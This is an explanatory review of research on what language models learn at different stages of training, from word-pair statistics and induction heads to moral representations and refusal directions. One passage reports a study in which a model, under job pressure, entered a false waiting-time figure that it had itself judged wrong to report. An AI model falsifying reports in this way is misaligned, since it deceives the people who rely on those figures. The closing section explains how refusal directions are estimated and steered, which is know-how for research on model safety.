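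In the billion-parameter Pythia, the best bigram subnetwork kept improving for more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions began to move away from bigram predictions, and it peaked at around step 4,000. After that, the subnetwork needed more parameters to reach the same accuracy. With 500,000 active parameters, the estimated correlation was 0.95 at step 4,000 and 0.92 at the end of training. The subnetwork also spread into later layers and into attention, which held 18% of it by the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that training may partly repurpose these parameters for more refined predictions.

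To test whether a fully trained model still needs the bigram subnetwork, Chang and Bergen set the subnetwork's parameters to zero. The model's loss rose steeply, and its text degenerated into repetitions of a single frequent token, such as a line break. Removing a random subset of the same size, distributed across the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. They also searched for the small subset of parameters that best preserves the full model's predictions, without reference to bigrams. In the billion-parameter Pythia, this subset shared 15 times as many parameters with the bigram subnetwork as expected by chance.

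If training had discarded the pair statistics, removing these parameters should have done little harm. The result therefore favours the view that models build on what they learn early. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the search can find bigram subnetworks even among untrained parameters. In a billion-parameter network with random weights and only the embeddings taken from a trained model, it found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 for the best one in the trained network. So finding a subnetwork reveals little about what training has stored outside the embeddings, and the argument depends on the removal experiment.

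That experiment shows that the parameters are important, but not that they matter because of bigrams. They lie where the network turns a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one, so damage there might ruin any prediction, including those that don't depend on word pairs. Chang and Bergen do not claim that a trained model makes a bigram prediction internally and then refines it. A more direct test would be to train a language model on text in which neighbouring words carry no information about each other, and see whether it learns longer patterns more slowly. Quirke and Belrose did something similar with pictures by making class averages uninformative.

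## What do language models learn after n-grams, and does it come suddenly?

N-gram counts can't help predict a name that never occurred in the training text. If a story has mentioned a "Mrs Vallory", a reader who sees "Mrs" again will half expect "Vallory", and a good language model should also give that name a higher probability. Models learn to make such predictions within a short window early in pretraining, and researchers have studied this change more closely than any other in pretraining.

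### Induction heads

An attention layer has several heads, each of which selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. An induction head uses another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Vallory smiled. Mrs" and every word is one token.

1. The earlier head adds to each token's activations a record of the token before it, so "Vallory" now carries the information that it follows "Mrs".
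2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for a token that follows "Mrs" and finds "Vallory".
3. It copies "Vallory" forward, which raises the probability of "Vallory" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified induction heads by giving models the same random sequence of tokens twice, because n-gram statistics don't help predict random tokens. The rule relates four tokens, the earlier pair and the current pair, so according to the distributional simplicity bias, models should learn it after word frequencies and word pairs.

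Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 until models had processed about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, meaning that the model typically gave the right token 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early in it. It then stayed there for the rest of training, whatever the size of the model. Induction heads formed during the same period in which the difference grew, and the overall loss briefly fell faster.

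As expected, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where the name had already appeared several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The timing also fits the apparent start of in-context learning in Pythia, whose loss on n-gram text began to fall a second time after about 2 billion tokens.

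There is good evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning in small models. One-layer models cannot form them, and never became much better at predicting later tokens. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token, one-layer models did improve, and deeper models improved earlier in training. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is only correlational and comes from about 15 checkpoints per model. The window may be when a model learns to combine its layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible as well as induction heads.

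*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same timing in a controlled task, where the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as the induction circuit formed. The first layer's direct contribution to the output had helped earlier in training, probably through a cruder strategy, but it hardly mattered once the circuit formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that, for a minimal task and a simplified transformer, the time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length quadruples the time.

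### Counting within a single text

Models also learn to use the simple statistics of an individual text before its complex ones. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Every sequence came from a new chain with its own random probabilities, so memorising probabilities from the training data would not help, and the model had to estimate them from each sequence itself.

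Suppose there are two tokens and the sequence so far is A B A B B A B A. Each token has occurred four times, so a unigram estimate gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each. But all three earlier A's were followed by B. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is

P(B after A) = (times B followed A + 1) / (times anything followed A + 2) = 4/5

The transformers first gave every token equal probability, then quickly moved to the unigram estimate. They improved only slightly for a long time before switching rapidly to the bigram estimate. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, as in an induction head. When each token depended on the two before it, models passed through uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram stages.

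The unigram stage seems to have delayed the bigram one. Edelman and colleagues also trained models on chains in which all tokens were equally common overall, which made unigram counts useless. These models learned the bigram solution much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Quirke and Belrose found the opposite with pictures, where making the class averages uninformative slowed learning. So low-order statistics can help or hinder learning higher-order ones, depending on the task.

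In a simplified model, the second layer starts learning the right solution before the first layer does, which may explain why the unigram solution comes first. The first gradient step pushes the second layer towards the right solution, but pushes the first layer to attend mostly to the current token. The first layer begins to favour the previous token only at the second step. Rende and colleagues' transformers also learned their last layer first. However, the simplified model spent little or no time at the unigram solution, so it doesn't fully explain the long plateau in transformers.

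### Finding stages without knowing what to look for

These experiments tested for stages the researchers already had in mind. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead looked for stages in a general property of the network, the local learning coefficient. It measures how degenerate the loss is, meaning how freely the parameters can change without increasing it.

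Take all the parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, so does their volume V. Leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings fill a circle with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second parameter can take any value. The settings then fill a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ = ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the circle by a factor of 100 but the strip by only 10. A lower λ means a more degenerate, and in this sense simpler, network.

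Calculating λ for a real network is impractical, so researchers estimate it by making small random changes to the parameters, favouring those that keep the loss low, and measuring how far the average loss rises. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate. λ is defined only at a minimum, which a network in training has not reached, but the estimates were stable throughout.

The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian statistics, which weighs how well different regions of parameter space fit the data. With n examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of

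n × loss + λ log n

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 50. Bayesian inference favors the first until there are about 43,000 examples, and then favors the second. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, though, and how far the analogy holds is an open question.

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and marked a boundary wherever the estimate of λ briefly stopped changing. They then looked for other changes between the boundaries.

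| Training steps | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | predictions approach bigram probabilities |
| 900–6,500 | learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and starts to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| after 17,000 | none found |

Training from other random starts gave similar stage boundaries. The match is encouraging because measuring λ doesn't use any information about n-grams or attention. But it is still a correlation, and the researchers chose what to measure within each stage. In the third stage λ fell, so the network became simpler while its predictions improved. Theories in which networks only become more complex don't account for this.

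The heads that would later form the induction circuit began passing information to each other in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. A fairly sudden change can therefore follow gradual preparation.

### When grammar arrives

Some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might connect "nests" to its adjective and another to its verb. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tracked how often the attention in BERT models linked words to their correct grammatical partners. This syntactic attention appeared abruptly at around step 20,000, while the loss was falling steeply. Around step 30,000, the models started to do much better at telling grammatical sentences from nearly identical ungrammatical ones, so researchers could see the change inside the network before its behaviour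 improved.

To find out whether the grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. These are the results after 100,000 steps (guessing would give a grammar score of 50%):

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
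| penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Syntactic attention probably matters for grammar in its own right. The penalty could have lowered the grammar score just by making the model worse at everything, but the model rewarded for syntactic attention had a much higher loss than the penalised one and still did better on grammar. Syntactic attention is not the only way to learn grammar, though, since the penalised model scored well above chance.

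The last row resembles the result with Markov chains, because holding back a natural early strategy slightly improved the model. This benefit was no longer significant after longer training. When the penalty lasted longer, the timing of its removal mattered more. The penalised models began to develop an alternative strategy at around step 6,000, and those that kept the penalty well beyond that point never showed the usual sharp rise in syntactic attention. The models turned out worst when Chen and colleagues removed the penalty while the alternative was developing.

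### Grammars with several levels

Grammar also creates dependencies between distant words. Researchers can't vary the grammar of English, so some use artificial languages. In Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, every sentence starts as a single hidden symbol. Rules replace that symbol with two others, then replace each of those with two more, and a third round produces eight tokens. The model has to predict the last token.

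The last token correlates most strongly with its immediate neighbour, because one rule produced both. Its correlations with tokens from more distant branches are weaker. In a small training set, chance correlations hide the weak ones. Leaving out a constant factor, the number of examples needed to detect a correlation that comes from ℓ levels up is

v × m^(2ℓ−1)

where v is the number of different symbols and m is the number of rules for each. Every extra level adds one more choice of rule on each of the two branches, so it multiplies the number of examples by m². For v = 32 and m = 8:

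| Levels | Preceding tokens the model can use | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 256 |
| 2 | 3 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 million |

The loss of trained transformers fell in steps at roughly these sizes. This language has 67 million possible sentences, so an n-gram model that counted whole sentences would need far more examples. A transformer can learn from fewer because it can use the correlations to identify which pairs of tokens come from the same hidden symbol, and then treat those pairs alike.

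All of these are correlations between two tokens, so the number of tokens involved does not explain the sequence. Nearby correlations come first because they are stronger, much as strong modes come first in linear networks. The experiment varied the amount of training data, not the time spent training.

*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) measured the order of learning over training time and found that it depends on the grammar. The sentences had four tokens and two levels of rules. In dense grammars, where each symbol has many likely rules, the model first learned to predict the last token from its neighbour, which took a number of steps proportional to the vocabulary size V. Learning to use the first two tokens as well took a number proportional to V³. Between these two stages, the loss stayed flat for a long time.

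In sparse grammars, where each symbol has only a few likely rules, there was no plateau. The model learned to use near and distant tokens together, in a time roughly proportional to the square root of V. Relative to the first improvement, distant tokens reduced the loss by more than in the dense grammar, so the plateau didn't disappear because they were less useful. Hierarchy therefore doesn't always produce separate stages. These transformers had under two million parameters, and it isn't clear whether sparse or dense grammars are the better model of English.

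### Are the jumps real?

Whether a change looks sudden depends partly on the timescale. Induction heads form between 1% and 2% of the way through a large model's training, which is a small part of the whole run but as long as all the training before it.

The choice of metric can also create a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. As accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Chen and colleagues recount a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scores like this.

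This argument doesn't explain the best-documented cases. Induction heads visibly affect the loss, which is a continuous measure. Chen and colleagues still found abrupt changes when they used continuous measures of grammatical ability, and when they plotted the results against the size of the network's weights instead of the number of training steps.

Averaging can have the reverse effect and hide jumps. If a hundred abilities each arrive suddenly but at different times, the average loss falls in a hundred small steps that look like a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps by following the loss on each token separately. They also split every change in loss by direction in parameter space:

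change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope along the direction × distance moved along it)

plus a correction for curvature. The directions were those in which the loss curves most sharply. A program then grouped tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

One model in the study learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but it didn't separate out the digits that require carrying a one. Those digits made up at most 51% of any group. When the loss was split by direction, they made up 97% of one group. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. For many of these groups, the loss along a direction changed sharply while the ordinary loss stayed smooth.

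In the addition model, about 36% of the groups had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none when the researchers used ordinary loss curves. But they defined the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a smooth curve has such a point. The figure is therefore better evidence of when learning happened than of how abrupt it was. Most learning may still be gradual, with induction heads and syntactic attention as exceptions.

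### From names to order of mention

Splitting the loss in this way requires many closely spaced checkpoints, which takes a lot of resources for large models. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) followed a change in a larger model, OLMo-2-7B, through ten published checkpoints. Zhou gave the model statements such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." followed by a question about what one of them eats, then measured how the activations at the end of the question changed when the question was about Bob instead of Alice.

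This change could reflect the name or the position of the fact, and reversing the two statements shows which. If the activations encode the name, the change should point in the same direction (a cosine of +1). If they encode whether the fact came first or second, it should point the opposite way (a cosine of −1). The cosine was +0.98 after 5 billion tokens of training and −0.61 by 42 billion, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly at that point.

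In several fully trained models, this encoding affects the answers. Zhou computed the average difference in activations between questions about, for example, the first and second facts in a list, and added it to the activations for a question about the first fact in a new list of four. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the intended fact in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%, while random changes of the same size almost never worked.

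The switch fits the pattern of learning simple cues first, because the name is a single word in the question, but finding its place in the list requires relating the question to the earlier statements. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the switch was sudden or took tens of billions of tokens.

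## Do moral judgments appear word by word before they appear in context?

A network that learns single words before combinations should learn the moral meaning of "betrayed" before it learns the moral meaning of a sentence whose words are harmless on their own. It should also learn some moral distinctions much earlier than others, because only some of them can be recognized from single words. An example with four phrases is small enough to work out exactly.

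### Freeing the guilty

Suppose a network has to learn which of four phrases are good (+1) and which are bad (−1). The table shows how four rules score each phrase, with a positive score meaning "good". The first rule ignores the words, the second uses only the verb, and the third adds a number for the verb to a number for the object. The numbers in these three rules minimise the average squared error.

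| Phrase | Share of data | Right answer | No words | Verb only | Sum of both words | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free the innocent | 40% | +1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.52 | +1 |
| free the guilty | 10% | −1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 | −1 |
| jail the innocent | 30% | −1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.36 | −1 |
| jail the guilty | 20% | +1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.04 | +1 |
| Accuracy | | | 60% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

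A network that learned simple statistics first would move through the rules from left to right. It would start by always answering "good", which is right 60% of the time, and then learn that "free" usually goes with good and "jail" with bad. The object alone would not help, because most phrases are good whether they contain "innocent" or "guilty", but together with the verb it raises accuracy to 90%. In the additive rule, every phrase starts at −0.36, "free" adds 0.88 and "guilty" adds 0.40. "Guilty" raises a phrase's score because two thirds of the phrases that contain it are good, compared with 57% of those that contain "innocent".

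The additive rule makes one mistake, "free the guilty", and this is also its most confident answer, since both words push the score up. During training, the score for this phrase rises from 0.20 to 0.60 to 0.92, moving away from the right answer of −1, while overall accuracy improves at every step. The same mistake occurs if we replace squared error with the usual loss for classifiers. The best additive rule then gives a probability of about 90% that freeing the guilty is good.

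Now suppose each phrase makes up a quarter of the data. Every word then appears equally often in good and bad phrases, so the additive rule gives every phrase a score of zero, as with exclusive-or. The network would stay at 50% accuracy until it learned how the words combine. The moral distinction is the same as before, but the network can no longer learn part of it early from single words.

The prediction applies less directly to language models, because pretraining has no labels for good and bad. A model learns to represent moral differences only as far as they help it predict text. For example, "betrayed" and "greeted" tend to occur with different words, so distinguishing them early in training improves the model's predictions. The prediction also covers only the order of learning, not the delay between stages, which can be short if simple and complex patterns tend to occur together.

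### Four onsets in one training run

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. It used 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model from the research institute Ai2. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and cover the first 36,000 steps of training, or about 76 billion tokens, compared with 2.2 trillion for the finished model.

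The tests used minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two. In 240 pairs, one sentence contained a morally loaded word and the other a neutral one. Another 200 pairs kept the action the same and changed its motive, its target, its consequence or the role of someone involved. The words that changed in these pairs were meant to be mild on their own, and 47 strong words such as "murder" were not allowed. Two further sets of 210 pairs tested sentiment and syntax.

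For each checkpoint and each of the model's 16 layers, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. The onset was the first checkpoint at which accuracy on held-out sentences, averaged over the layers, reached 0.70. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words a sentence contains.

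| Test | Example | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "She betrayed / greeted the woman" | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | "excellent / terrible food" | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning in context | lying to parents "to protect / humiliate her younger brother" | 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | "handed the finished report / handed finished the report" | 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

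Accuracy passed the threshold on moral words first and on moral meaning in context 4,000 steps later, as the worked example would suggest. But the paper cautions against reading too much into this. The order of the onsets exactly matches the order of the last column, so a test's onset may reflect little more than how well its vocabulary predicts the answer. When accuracy on moral meaning in context passed the threshold, it was only 8 points above what the words alone provide.

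The match between the two columns supports the general idea that networks first learn what single words reveal, although with only four tests it could be a coincidence. It is much weaker evidence that moral meaning in context is a separate stage with its own starting time.

The size of the delay also depends on the threshold. An accuracy of 0.70 is less than halfway from chance to the final level for moral words, but about three quarters of the way for moral meaning in context, so a fixed threshold makes the harder test look later. With a threshold of 0.60, the onset for moral meaning in context would have been at around step 2,000. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated this test with four different splits into training and test sentences, the onset came at step 4,000 for two splits and step 7,000 for the other two. The later two came after the onset for syntax, which was measured with only one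 split, so the order of syntax and moral meaning in context is unsettled.

The checkpoints also can't show how moral words relate to the n-gram stages, because OLMo-2 had processed about 2 billion tokens by step 1,000, and Pythia models had already moved away from word-pair statistics by that point.

### What an untrained network scores

At step 0, when OLMo-2's weights were still random, the average accuracy on moral words was already 0.586. Even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn to recognise words that occur in both its training and test sentences. The noise tests described below suggest that most of this comes from the early layers, which are closest to the words.

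The jump to about 0.75 at step 1,000 is still large compared with this baseline. Accuracy then kept rising until it reached 0.94 at step 4,000, although the paper describes the jump as a sudden transition to the final level.

The paper also trained separate probes for six kinds of moral concern and reported the accuracy of the best layer for each. The untrained network's scores, between 62.5% and 75%, are weak evidence that it already encoded anything about morality, because each test had only 16 sentences and taking the best of 16 layers favours lucky results. If the layers were independent, guessing would produce a best score of at least 11 out of 16 (69%) in 83% of cases. The same problem makes the order in which the six concerns emerged unreliable. Authority seemed to come first and sanctity, loyalty and liberty last, but the paper attributes these differences to sampling noise.

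### Does the model use the context?

When two sentences differ in a single word, that word is always enough to tell them apart, however mild it is. One of the pairs contrasts a judge who takes a gift to free an innocent prisoner with one who takes a gift to free a guilty prisoner. A probe could get this pair right just by checking for "innocent". In the four-phrase example, the probe has to combine words only because "jail the innocent" and "jail the guilty" are included.

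Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three of the four constructions (motive, target, consequence and role) and tested them on the fourth, in which almost all the contrasting words were new. On the finished model, the probes were right 84.8% of the time on average, and at least 80% of the time for every construction. The bag-of-words classifier was right 59.8% of the time.

This kind of transfer also appears early in training:

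| Step | Accuracy on the unseen construction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.78 |
| 9,000 | about 0.82 |
| 36,000 | 0.83 |

It passed 0.70 by step 3,000, which is 2,000 steps before the onset in the main test. So the model still learns moral words before moral meaning in context, by 2,000 or 4,000 steps depending on the measure.

The transfer result shows that the probe doesn't merely memorise words, but it might still rely on the meanings of single words. A language model probably represents "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" in similar ways even without context, because all three are unpleasant. A probe trained on "humiliate" could then transfer to "hurt", while a bag-of-words classifier couldn't, because it treats the two words as unrelated. Unpleasantness can't explain every pair, though. Giving bread to a hungry stranger is better than giving it to a wealthy one,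 although "hungry" is the less pleasant word. A stricter test would include pairs in which the same word makes one action better and another worse. For example, "guilty" makes it better to jail someone and worse to free them.

The method may also have limited accuracy in the main test to about 0.77. Averaging the activations over a sentence discards much of the information about which words belong together. The two tests that depend on this information, syntax and moral meaning in context, levelled off at almost the same accuracy. Larger models might do better, but the paper tested moral meaning in context only on the 1B model.

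### Adding noise to see further change

Accuracy on moral words hardly changes after step 4,000, so it can't reveal whether the model's representation of them continues to develop. Reblitz-Richardson proposed a second measure, fragility, which asks how much random noise a probe can tolerate:

critical noise = smallest noise level σ at which the probe's accuracy falls below 0.6

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a low critical noise means the representation is fragile. This may be because the two kinds of sentence lie close together in activation space, or because the difference between them depends on only a few directions.

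In the initial results, critical noise averaged over the layers was about 18 between steps 4,000 and 10,000, then fell to 4.7 by step 36,000. Late layers tolerated up to 15 times as much noise as early ones.

Most of this was an artefact of scale. A typical activation in OLMo-2 is about 0.13 in the early layers and 1.0 in the late ones, so noise with σ = 0.5 is nearly four times as large as the signal in an early layer but only half as large in a late one. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations to the same typical size in every layer, critical noise was nearly constant (13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000), and the late layers' advantage shrank to a factor of about two. The corrected measure therefore gives little sign that the representation of moral words became more or less robust after accuracy levelled off.

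Fragility differed between some models with nearly the same accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint from step 1,000 and trained copies of it on three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writings by Darwin. Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% in all three cases. Corrected for scale, critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the two kinds of natural text. This suggests that training a model on repeated moral statements makes its representation of moral words more fragile than training it on ordinary prose does. The evidence is thin, because the confidence interval for the difference between the statements and the stories runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

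### From one moral direction to several

The probes for moral words can also show how different moral concerns relate to each other. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) applied six probes to the same 37 checkpoints, one for each concern in Moral Foundations Theory. This psychological theory traces moral judgments to separate concerns, here care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations. The average cosine between these directions is near 0 if the concerns have nothing in common and 1 if the model has a single direction for all six.

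| Step | Average cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

The six probe directions first became more alike and then slowly became less alike. The model may have first learned a general distinction between moral and neutral words, then finer ones between kinds of moral concern. But the early rise in similarity is hard to interpret, because it would happen whether or not the general distinction came first. An untrained network has no moral information to find, so its probe directions are mostly noise, and random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity therefore starts near zero and rises as signal replaces noise. The later decline is more informative, because accuracy was stable by then, but it is small.

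In the finished model, the moral probes had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes built the same way for unrelated concepts such as tense, number and topic. The component the moral probes share is therefore not just a response to unusual words. But moral sentences are more emotional than neutral ones, and the study did not test whether emotion explains the overlap. It also used the same 240 sentence pairs, which differ in a morally loaded word, so it cannot show when models learn moral meaning that depends on context.

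Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied finished models instead of checkpoints. They compared seven pretrained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. They computed a direction for each of five moral foundations from short descriptions of wrongdoing, then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all 35 combinations of pretrained model and foundation, the directions separated the posts better than chance, though sometimes only slightly.

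Post-training made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral-7B, but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. In both studies, models could already tell moral concerns apart before post-training. Yu and colleagues' evidence is broader, covering four model families and natural text, but without checkpoints it can't show what models learn first. In the larger OLMo-3, moral directions were already close to their final form at step 1,000, whereas *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found only a weak precursor of refusal before post-training.

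### Reading, judging and acting

All these onsets come from probes, so they do not show when the model starts to use moral information in its judgments. In finished models, Yu and colleagues added the direction for a moral foundation to the activations, and the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted towards that foundation. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. This worked in nearly all of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Such directions can therefore change a model's answers, but this does not show that the model normally relies on them.

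In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked what models rely on when they complete a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". The models might rely on the moral content, on a general ability to evaluate conduct, or on the word "morally". The researchers wrote pairs of phrases in which one version was better than the other, morally or by another standard such as prudence or good manners, and tested 14 models on them with and without the word "morally".

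In each model they identified ten attention heads that seemed to matter especially for moral answers. But these heads' share of the total effect was the same for moral as for non-moral judgments when the prompt contained "morally", and 10% smaller for moral judgments when it didn't. The heads also mattered for scenarios that the researchers had not written. On 400 examples from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral situations, disabling them removed 37 to 39% of the difference between the model's scores for acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3%.

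The models could also identify which standard was at stake. In 81 to 92% of cases, when prompted for what a phrase was "a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard that human annotators had chosen. But this information had little influence on which version the models preferred. In seven of the eight models where Liga and colleagues tested this, removing the direction for moral words weakened the preference for the morally better version by only 2 to 11%.

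A linear probe could also identify the standard from the output of the ten important heads, with 83% accuracy. It did equally well on the output of ten random heads, although disabling those made almost no difference to the judgments. A probe's accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of whether a component matters. In an exploratory test on OLMo-3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson's June study also found that moral words were easiest to read in the middle layers, while changes to the earliest layer had the largest effect. The test lacked the controls needed to trust the exact layers.

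Surface cues can mislead researchers as well as models. Liga and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many learned features that ideally each stand for one concept. In one small Llama model, 91 features responded strongly to moral prompts, with an average activation of 0.150, and hardly at all to neutral ones (0.001). But these features were mostly detecting the last word of the prompt. When the neutral prompts ended in "morally", the average activation rose to 0.096, and when the moral prompts ended in "typically", it fell to 0.007.

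The study covers only finished models, so it is unknown whether the heads for general evaluation form when moral words become readable or much later. Researchers could find out by disabling heads at successive OLMo checkpoints.

Even very capable models judge people partly by adding up their separate acts. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models compare people described by one act, and then people described by two. The sum of the ratings for the two single acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings for the pairs. Some of the remaining variation was systematic. A person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong ranked above a person with two minor virtues, even when the sums were nearly equal. The average advantage was 35 points on the scale used to rank chess players, enough to win about 55% of direct comparisons. Adding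 is a more reasonable rule here than in the four-phrase example, because a person's second act does not usually reverse the meaning of the first.

A model that judges correctly may still act against its judgment. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this by asking models first which option someone should choose in a difficult situation, and then to choose in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital employee's job depends on reporting an average waiting time below thirty minutes, but the true figure is thirty-eight. The post-trained OLMo-3-7B judged that the employee should report the true figure, but entered a false one in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, the model chose the option it had judged to be wrong about one time in five, and it did so more often than in versions without the pressure.

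Part of this gap may arise because the model could reason before giving its judgment but had to choose its action immediately. Its choices moved back towards its judgment when it first reasoned about what was at stake. Pretraining alone does not determine whether a model has such a gap. Meta's post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B had one, but the study found none in Tulu 3, which Ai2 built from the same pretrained weights with a different post-training recipe.

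## When in training does refusal appear?

In the released checkpoints, refusal mostly appears late. This is expected, however early a model learns about harm, because developers usually add examples of refusal only after pretraining. But some base models, which have only been pretrained, already refuse up to half of harmful requests. Researchers disagree about whether post-training creates refusal or strengthens a tendency the model already had.

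### How to estimate a refusal direction

Much of the evidence comes from refusal directions, a method that Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, describes the usual estimate, which compares average activations at one layer just before the model produces the first token of its reply:

refusal direction = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

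Researchers estimate the refusal direction from two sets of requests, without using the model's replies. They can therefore compute it even for a model that never refuses, but the vector may then reflect only how the two sets differ in content. To test whether a direction affects refusal, researchers change the activations along it and count refusals.

It is not obvious why a single direction should serve for requests about poison, fraud and hacking alike. Labunets traces this to the way refusals begin. When SFT trains a model to start its reply with token r, gradient descent pushes the last layer's activations along

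w_r − Σ p_k w_k

where w_k is the vector the model uses to score token k, and p_k is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal in the training data opens with "I", then w_r is the same for every harmful request, and training pushes them all in much the same direction. Labunets checked this in OLMo-2 1B. Small training steps on refusals moved the average activation along the refusal direction, and steps on other replies moved it the opposite way. The match was clearest in a middle layer and was only partial. It suggests that the refusal direction is to some extent a trace of the stock phrases in the training data.

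### Refusal through the released checkpoints

Ai2 has released checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR, along with the final model. Labunets tested all five on 60 harmful requests. The pretrained model refused few of them, and changing its activations along its estimated refusal direction had a negligible effect. The four later versions refused nearly all of the requests. Changing activations along the estimated direction affected refusal after SFT, but the effect was much larger after DPO and the later stages.

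The direction hardly changed after SFT, and its length stayed about the same. So the later models may depend more on a direction that SFT had already produced. The comparison can't show that DPO caused this, because the stages also differ in their data and in how long they ran.

It also can't show when refusal appears within SFT, because there is only one version per stage. Refusal may need little training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,280 examples, 256 of them about safety. Llama-3.1-8B then answered only 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

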